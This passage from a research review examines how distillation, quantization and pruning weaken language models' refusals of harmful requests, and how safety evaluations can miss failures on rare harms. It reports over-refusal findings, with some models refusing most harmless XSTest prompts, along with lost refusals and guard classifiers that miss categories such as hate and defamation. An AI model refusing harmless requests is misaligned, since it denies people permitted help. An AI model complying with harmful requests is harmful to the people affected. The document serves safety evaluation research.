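Distillation in the chat template made every student less safe on both tests. But fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage in half of the comparisons, which means that much of the problem comes from further training on harmless data. The students kept all their layers, so reduced depth cannot explain why they became less safe.

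Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models associate the template's tokens with deciding whether to refuse, and that thousands of harmless chats weaken the association. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal appears at the end of the template. The students trained on plain text were safer but less useful. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template but only to 23.6 without it.

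The teacher's template mattered too. When only the student or only the teacher used the chat template, Llama's unsafe-response rate on HarmBench stayed between 11% and 14%. These figures suggest that the damage depends more on the two templates matching than on the student's template, which Budathoki and colleagues conclude is the main cause. A student may also learn less from a teacher that uses a different format, which would leave its refusals and its other behaviour intact.

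The refusal direction changed more in the students distilled with the template, where its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.53 to 0.75, than in those distilled with plain text, where it was 0.97 to 0.99. But Budathoki and colleagues calculated the direction using harmless prompts from the same collection as the training data, so part of the change may reflect the students' familiarity with those prompts. The plain-text Llama student gave more than twice as many unsafe answers on HarmBench as the original model, even though its refusal direction had hardly changed.

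### Learning refusals from a safer teacher

Adding refusals to the training data as a remedy can instead make a student model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained three students to imitate the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 adversarial prompts in ten languages. The teacher itself gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The study could not use probability-based distillation because OpenAI does not reveal o1-mini's probabilities.

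They tested the students on 3,150 prompts from another collection. The table gives unsafe-response rates.

| Student | Original | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again in repeated training runs, but Llama's was small enough to be due to chance. Three students with 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, so the problem is not limited to very small models. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a small added set gave a similar result of 19.8%.

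Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that several problems combined. They think the most important was forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases some of what a student had already learned. All three students became worse at school mathematics, even when they learned only from simple refusals. The researchers also blame "boundary replies", which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing. These made up about a third of the teacher's replies, and simple refusals made up 57%. A student can copy the helpful tone of a boundary reply without learning the judgement behind it. Distillation may also have amplified the teacher's weaknesses.

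Training on simple refusals made two of the students safer than they were originally. But the test contained only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether they also began to refuse harmless ones, which is a real risk. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained to refuse immediately, without reasoning, refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

The experiment also partly tested what happens when training data leaves something out, because the data had no Swahili or Javanese. Llama's unsafe-response rate fell by 2 to 3 points in both languages. Qwen became less safe in them, partly because it had previously given invalid replies to 87% of the Swahili prompts and now wrote more coherent text. So a gap in the data did not always make a model less safe. But the harms were similar in every language, so the students could apply what they had learned in one language to another.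 A harder test would be to leave an obscure danger out of the data in all ten languages.

### Small models distilled from reasoning models

DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared these with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. It used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model could recognise risky content, and open questions to test whether it refused. The table shows averages across the six models, with the ordinary version first.

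| Area | Risk recognised | Refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 76.2% → 74.0% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 5.6% → 3.1% |
| Discrimination | 68.7% → 53.8% | 30.0% → 24.2% | 5.4% → 2.4% |
| Violation of values | 82.6% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 85.4% | 5.7% → 3.7% |

The overall refusal rate hardly differed, but all six distilled models refused fewer requests involving discrimination, which had the lower refusal rate to begin with. This would be expected if weak refusals fail first. But harmful replies about discrimination also became less common, so many of the lost refusals must have become harmless answers. Discrimination is not known to be rare in either the training text or the safety data, so the result is not direct evidence about rare harms.

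Zhang, Lei and colleagues then trained the distilled models on about 50,000 more examples that mixed reasoning with safety instructions on subjects such as discrimination. The average refusal rate rose to 66.9%, higher than in the ordinary versions, and harmful replies fell to 1.6%. This training added no layers, so the models' earlier weakness came from how they had been trained before.

Other work has looked for the cause in the written reasoning that students copy. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on R1's safe responses still gave harmful ones. In some examples, the reasoning identified a danger but then elaborated on it, so students were trained on the elaboration as well as the safe ending. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning determined whether an R1-distilled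 Llama model refused. A refusal that depends on one sentence could be easy to disrupt, whatever the topic. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

A student can become unsafe through distillation without losing any layers and without an obvious gap or fault in its training examples. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from teachers with unsafe habits, using data that researchers had filtered to remove those habits. Unsafe behaviour still rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting, although results varied widely between training runs.

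### Distilled safety classifiers

Some developers screen prompts and replies with separate classifiers, which they also compress. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), a team at Meta built a classifier small enough to fit on a phone. They cut a Llama model from 16 layers to 12, narrowed its MLPs, stored its weights in 4 bits and distilled it from a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The finished classifier took up 440 MB.

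The F1 score combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In English, the compressed classifier scored 0.904, compared with 0.899 for an uncompressed model of similar origin and 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation added 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Results in other languages were mixed. The score rose from 0.798 to 0.844 in Portuguese but fell from 0.939 to 0.873 in French.

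Fedorov and colleagues report no results by type of harm, so the average could hide a drop in performance on one category. They warn that some categories, including defamation and elections, may require up-to-date facts. A small classifier could similarly have trouble with an obscure danger, because it may not have learned what the danger's name refers to.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a small student model blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for its teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B. The models most often missed hate and defamation, followed by illicit acts. The teacher let through about a quarter of the harmful prompts, so distillation caused only a small part of the student's failures.

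Guard models' performance can also vary greatly between categories without any compression. On content governed by Instagram's rules, *Poly-Guard* (2025) found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, and suggested that training data under-represents some risks. But misrepresentation may also be harder to detect from text alone, since a false identity can look just like a real one.

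### Half the layers or half the width

*UniComp* includes a comparison that comes closer to separating the effect of missing layers from that of missing examples. It tested two 4-billion-parameter Minitron students, which Nvidia made from Llama-3.1-8B. Nvidia removed the second half of the layers for one and narrowed the network for the other, then put both through the same distillation. The table shows how much knowledge and reasoning ability each version retained, and the share of harmful requests it refused.

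| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge retained | Reasoning retained | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 99.8% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 83.7% | 40.2% | 77.9% |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 92.3% | 47.0% | 36.0% |
| Minitron, narrower | 95.1% | 61.4% | 35.6% |

Removing layers hurt reasoning more than narrowing the network did. The student with fewer layers solved 30% of school mathematics problems, and the narrower one solved 52%. But their refusal rates were almost identical, which suggests that the missing layers were not the main reason for the lost refusals.

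The distillation data is a more likely cause. *UniComp* does not state whether the two students had any safety training. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the base version of the same Llama model gave harmful answers to about two-thirds of the prompts, so a student that never learned to refuse might be expected to have a refusal rate of roughly 36%. The distillation used about 94 billion tokens, so the amount of data was not the problem. Dhoka and colleagues needed only one million tokens to restore refusals after removing layers, but their data included harmful requests.

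Part of the gap between knowledge and reasoning scores comes from the test format, since most of the knowledge questions were multiple-choice and the mathematics problems were not. Still, the student with fewer layers scored 60.9% on a broad exam, compared with 61.4% for the original, so it kept a lot of knowledge and could probably give useful answers to some of the requests it no longer refused.

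The overall safety score in *UniComp* obscures the drop in refusals because it also averages in resistance to adversarial prompts and the handling of harmless ones. As a result, both students kept about 85% of the original's score. The adversarial results also look unreliable. Thirteen of the 19 figures exactly match a number in the column for harmful requests, which suggests a copying error. This also casts doubt on the finding that safety had almost no correlation with general performance (−0.04), which was calculated from the overall score.

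### Missing layers or missing examples

To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment. They could make two students of equal size from the same model, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, and distil each one separately on two datasets. The first dataset would include refusals of certain rare harms, and the second would replace those examples with the same number of refusals of common harms. In the following invented results for new requests about the rare harms, missing examples are the main cause.

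| Student | Rare harms included | Rare harms left out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower, all layers | 80% refused | 50% refused |
| Fewer layers | 78% refused | 47% refused |

If missing layers were the main cause, the two rows would differ much more than the two columns. The depth version of the hypothesis also predicts that removing layers would reduce refusals of rare harms more than refusals of common ones, even when the data covers both. The students should therefore also be tested on common harms.

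A third set of data could include harmless encyclopedia passages about the rare dangers but no refusals involving them. If those passages restored most of the missing refusals, the student model had lacked information about the dangers. If only adding examples of refusals helped, it had lacked training in refusing, and the harm's rarity in safety training would matter more than its rarity in ordinary text.

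## Can safety evaluations detect failures on rare harms?

Most studies of compressed models report a single refusal rate for several hundred prompts. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, 25 of them about rare harms, and compression reduces refusals of those 25 from 24 to 14. The refusal rate for rare harms falls by 40 percentage points, but if nothing else changes, the overall rate falls by only two points.

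A two-point fall is easy to dismiss as chance, because compression removes some refusals and adds others. If 25 of the 500 prompts lost their refusal and 15 gained one, the net loss would be ten refusals, or two points. An imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

In Kaya's audit, pooling results across models hid an effect on one of them. With compliant openings, 4-bit rounding made Qwen2.5-3B's reply harmful on 68 prompts where the original model's was safe, and safe on 33 where the original's was harmful, which is strong evidence of a change. Across all three models, the counts were 138 and 112, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.11).

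Splitting the results by category avoids this problem but leaves few prompts in each group. If a model refuses a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts, a standard 95% interval for its true refusal rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If a model refuses nine of the ten prompts in a category, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Even if it refuses all ten, the lower limit is 72%.

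### What the usual test sets contain

Compression studies mostly draw on the same six collections.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | No labels |
| HarmBench | 320 in the standard text test | Seven, including chemical and biological harms |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Six broad ones, about 52 prompts each on average |
| XSTest | 200, plus 250 harmless | Sorted mainly by wording, such as words with two meanings |
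| WildJailbreak | 2,000 adversarial, plus 210 harmless | Compression studies report one overall rate |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44, with ten prompts each |

Many studies use only part of a prompt collection. Li and Harris's main WildJailbreak results are consistent with 96 prompts, and Kaya used 600 in two separate batches. Xu and colleagues used all of AdvBench, all of XSTest and the 320 HarmBench prompts. But a larger total doesn't help detect failures on rare harms if the results are pooled or the prompts have no topic labels.

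None of these collections records how often a topic appears in training text. The test designers choose how many prompts each category gets. *SORRY-Bench* gives every category the same number, so fraud, which people write about often, gets as many as animal-related crimes. A single category could also mix common and rare topics. For example, a chemical weapons category could include both chlorine gas, which appears in many histories of the First World War, and a compound known only to specialists.

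### Published results by type of harm

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison of this kind. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token. The report compares the 16-bit original with 8-bit and 4-bit versions across 15 categories of harm. Each category has 100 human-written conversations, and each version replied to every conversation three times. A reply to a harmful request counts as safe if the model refuses or helps with a different goal, for example by offering safety resources.

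Reflection AI gives no intervals for these rates. Each category has 30 harmful single prompts and 40 longer conversations with at least one harmful turn, so it contains at least 70 harmful requests. The intervals below assume 100 harmful requests per category and treat the three replies to each request as one observation.

| Category | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Approximate 95% interval at 4 bits |
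|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 83.3% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 73–88% |
| Chemical weapons | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.8% | 80–93% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 87.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 80–93% |
| Illegal activities | 91.6% | 92.5% | 88.3% | 81–93% |
| All 15 categories | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% | Not estimated |

At 4 bits, the rate fell in eight categories, rose in five and stayed the same in two. The largest fall, 3.3 points, was in illegal activities such as theft and smuggling, which are well-known harms. The rate rose by an average of 0.1 points in the three weapons categories in the table and fell by an average of 0.6 points in the other twelve.

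This result does not support the idea that refusals of specialist harms fail first, but the test is weak. If a tenth of the labels in a category changed between versions, the change in its rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points for a single set of replies, and somewhat less for an average of three. The fall of 1.2 points for biological weapons could therefore be a real loss of several points or no loss. The quantization was also so mild that the model lost few refusals of any kind, so it is hard to tell which kind would fail first.

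In the same tables, nine of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested had their lowest rate of refusing or redirecting on requests about biological weapons. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, refused or redirected only 24.4% of those requests, compared with 61.7% of requests that would violate someone's privacy. If low rates reflect small refusal margins, harsher compression could do more damage to refusals about biology. The low rates may also have causes other than rarity. Many of the harmful prompts had an ambiguous purpose, and a dangerous question about biology can look much like an ordinary scientific one.

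An earlier study, *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024), controlled the wording of its prompts by starting all 56 questions with "How to". The questions cover seven topics at eight levels of severity. Human raters judged how often Vicuna-13B complied when asked directly.

| Version | Complied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.9% | 23–47% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 39.3% | 28–52% |
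| 4-bit AWQ | 44.6% | 32–58% |

The intervals overlap heavily. They also don't account for every version having answered the same questions, and a paired comparison would be more sensitive. Belkhiter and colleagues found that compliance generally fell as severity rose, at least without the most elaborate adversarial methods, and that this pattern was clearer after AWQ. If the rare harms in a test were more severe than the common ones, severity could hide an effect of rarity or be mistaken for one. Belkhiter and colleagues did not report results by topic, and eight questions per topic would have been too few to show much.

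Other studies report results for specialist subjects or by category, but not by rarity. According to *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit quantization reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful medical requests by 17.8%, while its accuracy on a medical exam fell by only 1.7%. The study did not separate common medical topics from obscure ones. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) breaks down results for quantized models by category, but it uses multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can identify what is safe, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

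In two pruning studies, models failed most persistently on misinformation. Hasan and colleagues found that models were consistently more willing to produce it than other harmful content. When Si and colleagues removed weights from Mistral-7B to make it safer, its unsafe replies on HarmBench fell from 137 across six categories to seven, all misinformation. People often write about false information, so something other than rarity must make these refusals weak.

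### Rare topics and rare outputs

A harmful answer can be rare because few people ask about the topic or because the model seldom gives such an answer, and the two cases call for different tests. Suppose a service receives a billion requests. An obscure danger accounts for 100 of them, and the model answers 40% of those harmfully. A familiar danger accounts for 100,000, and the model answers 0.01% of those harmfully. The obscure danger leads to 40 harmful answers and the familiar one to about ten. Testing more prompts about the obscure danger would reveal its failures, but finding those on the familiar danger requires sampling many replies to the same prompts.

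Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of rarity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests. For each request, they first generated one reply by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
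|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the automatic judge may inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly labelled one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The figures for Phi-4 and OLMo-3-7B are far below that, so the judge's error rate on their replies must have been lower. Still, anyone measuring very rare outputs needs to check the positive cases by hand.

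Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They drew replies from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. For a request $c$, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

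where $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the replies from the copy, $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities under the original and the copy, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those replies is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 0.2 divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000.

If a model gives a harmful answer about once in 10,000 replies, an ordinary sample of 500 replies will contain none about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues could estimate such probabilities with 500 replies by sampling from an altered copy of the model and weighting the replies to correct for the difference. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The copy must be able to produce every harmful reply the original might give, but it must not differ so much that a few heavily weighted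 replies dominate the estimate. They therefore mixed the two models' predictions and searched for the settings that gave the most stable results.

The method can also measure how much wording matters. Grok-3, an xAI model, produced 25 rewordings of each request that were not designed to make a harmful reply more likely. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. A difference in results between one question about a rare harm and one about a common harm could therefore easily come from phrasing alone.

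Grok-3 refused to reword four biosecurity requests, so this part of the study covered 309 requests instead of 313. Tools used to prepare a test can remove requests about specialist dangers, and only a count by topic would reveal the omission.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often randomly drawn prompts would make a model produce one particular output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the more practical question of what a test with a few hundred prompts can predict about a deployment with many thousands.

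They defined a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour in question. If $p_i$ is this probability for prompt $i$, the chance of at least one such reply to $n$ prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of this risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues transformed each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the relationship between the score and the logarithm of its rarity is close to a straight line:

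$$\log\frac{1}{n}\approx a\,\psi_n+b$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger values of $n$.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst case 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of a chosen sentence or keyword rather than of a complete and useful answer, and the researchers did not sort the substances by how often each appears in training text.

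The forecasts assume that prompts in the small test and in deployment come from the same distribution. A test with no requests about an obscure toxin cannot be used to predict how the model will respond to such requests, however well the line fits the other prompts.

Some methods do not need access to the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for extreme behaviour in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass a harder one, and a tenth of those pass the hardest, the overall probability is one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured very long and repetitive replies instead of harmful ones. Measuring such replies could still be useful for models with missing layers, which often get stuck in loops. The prompts come from an artificial distribution,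 so the results can be used to compare models but not to predict how often real users would see the behaviour.

None of these studies compared a model with its compressed version. Such a comparison could reveal damage that ordinary tests miss. If compression raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0.001% to 0.1%, a test with one reply to each of 100 prompts would probably find no harmful answers from either version. Over a million requests, the expected number would rise from ten to 1,000. Researchers would have to make a less safe copy of each version, because a copy of the original might not produce harmful replies that only the compressed model is likely to give.

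The same method could measure refusal margins. With a judge of compliance in place of a judge of harm, it gives the probability $Q$ that a model complies with a request, and the margin can be written as

$$m=\log\frac{1-Q}{Q}$$

The natural log-odds of refusal are 2.2 when a model complies 10% of the time and 6.9 when it complies 0.1%. A fall from 6.9 to 2.2 would be a serious loss of protection even if the most likely reply were still a refusal.

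### A decisive experiment

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by choosing prompts as in the recognition-depth experiment, from a list of dangers sorted by how often they appear in OLMo's training text and safety data. The dangers would have names of similar length, and the prompts would use the same wording and be paired with matching harmless questions. Researchers could mainly compare the dangers mentioned most and least often in the training text, with safety examples equally scarce for both groups.

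Experts who don't know the counts would also rate each danger's severity, so that researchers could compare common and rare dangers of equal severity. Each danger needs several wordings because phrasing can change the result so much. Harmless questions are just as important, because harmful prompts alone would not show whether the model refuses too much. When Xu and colleagues reduced the key-value cache of Yi-1.5-9B to 2 bits, the model refused 85.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe ones it had previously refused.

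The original model and every compressed version would answer the same requests. One version should skip some late layers, another the same number of earlier layers, and others should use quantization or pruning. Skipping layers only while the model processes the prompt would preserve more of its ability to write. Each method should be applied at a strength that reduces refusals of common harms by about the same amount. An 8-bit version would show how many labels change when quantization does little damage.

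Researchers would again pair rare-harm requests with common-harm requests that have equal refusal margins. This also prevents absolute loss and retention from conflicting, because two groups with the same starting refusal rate rank in the same order on both measures.

Matching rare and common requests by margin can mislead if the margins are measured poorly. Suppose rare harms have an average margin of 1 and common harms an average of 3. If a request from each group measures 2, chance has probably raised the rare request's measurement and lowered the common one's, so the rare request's true margin is probably still smaller. Compression would then seem to weaken refusals of rare harms more, even if its effect depended only on the margin. Estimating each margin from many replies would reduce this problem.

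The statistical test asks whether the effect of compression depends on rarity. For request $i$, let $C$ be 1 for the compressed model and 0 for the original, $R_i$ be 1 for a rare harm and 0 for a common one, and $m_i$ be the original margin. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})}=a_i+\beta C+\gamma R_iC+\delta m_iC$$

where $a_i$ allows each request its own starting level, $\beta$ is the effect of compression on common harms, and $\delta$ allows that effect to vary with the margin. The hypothesis is about $\gamma$. A negative value means that compression weakens refusals of rare harms more than refusals of common harms with the same margin.

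| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Rare harms lose more refusals, but not after matching for margin | Small refusal margins |
| Matched rare harms lose more only when late layers are missing | Dependence on late layers |
| Matched rare harms lose more under quantization and pruning as well | Weakly stored knowledge |
| Rare harms lose no more refusals than common ones, even without matching | None of these |

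The unmatched comparison also matters. If rarity causes small margins, matching on margin removes part of rarity's effect from the comparison, but users would still face the full loss.

### How many requests it would take

Suppose compression changes the label of a share $c$ of requests in each group, and researchers want to detect a difference of $\Delta$ between the two groups' changes in refusal rate. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

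$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,c}{\Delta^2}$$

independent requests. In Kaya's tests with compliant openings, 4-bit quantization changed 8 to 18.5% of labels. The table assumes 18%.

| Extra loss on rare harms | Requests per group |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 126 |
| 10 points | 283 |
| 5 points | 1,130 |
| 3 points | 3,140 |

Different wordings of a question about the same danger give correlated results. With four wordings per danger and a correlation of 0.3, the required number of requests rises by a factor of 1.9. Detecting a 10-point difference would then take about 135 rare and 135 common dangers, or 1,080 harmful requests in total. If only half of the rare dangers had a common partner with the same margin, the initial list would need about twice as many rare dangers. Comparing the rarity effect between two compression methods, which distinguishes late layers from weak storage, could require up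 to twice as many dangers again.

By the same calculation, a comparison of two categories with ten prompts each could reliably detect only differences of about 53 points or more. With 25 rare-harm prompts and 475 others, the threshold falls to about 24 points. That test would probably detect the 40-point loss in the opening example if evaluators had planned to analyse the rare harms separately and did so. Planning matters because checking 15 independent categories at the 5% level gives a 54% chance of finding at least one false difference.

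Kaya's audit shows that a moderate sample can make two nearly identical models appear to behave differently. A second copy of 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, rebuilt with almost the same weights, raised harmful replies by 0.7 points on the first 150 prompts, compared with 4.7 for the first copy. On all 562 prompts, the increases were 4.8 and 6.2 points.
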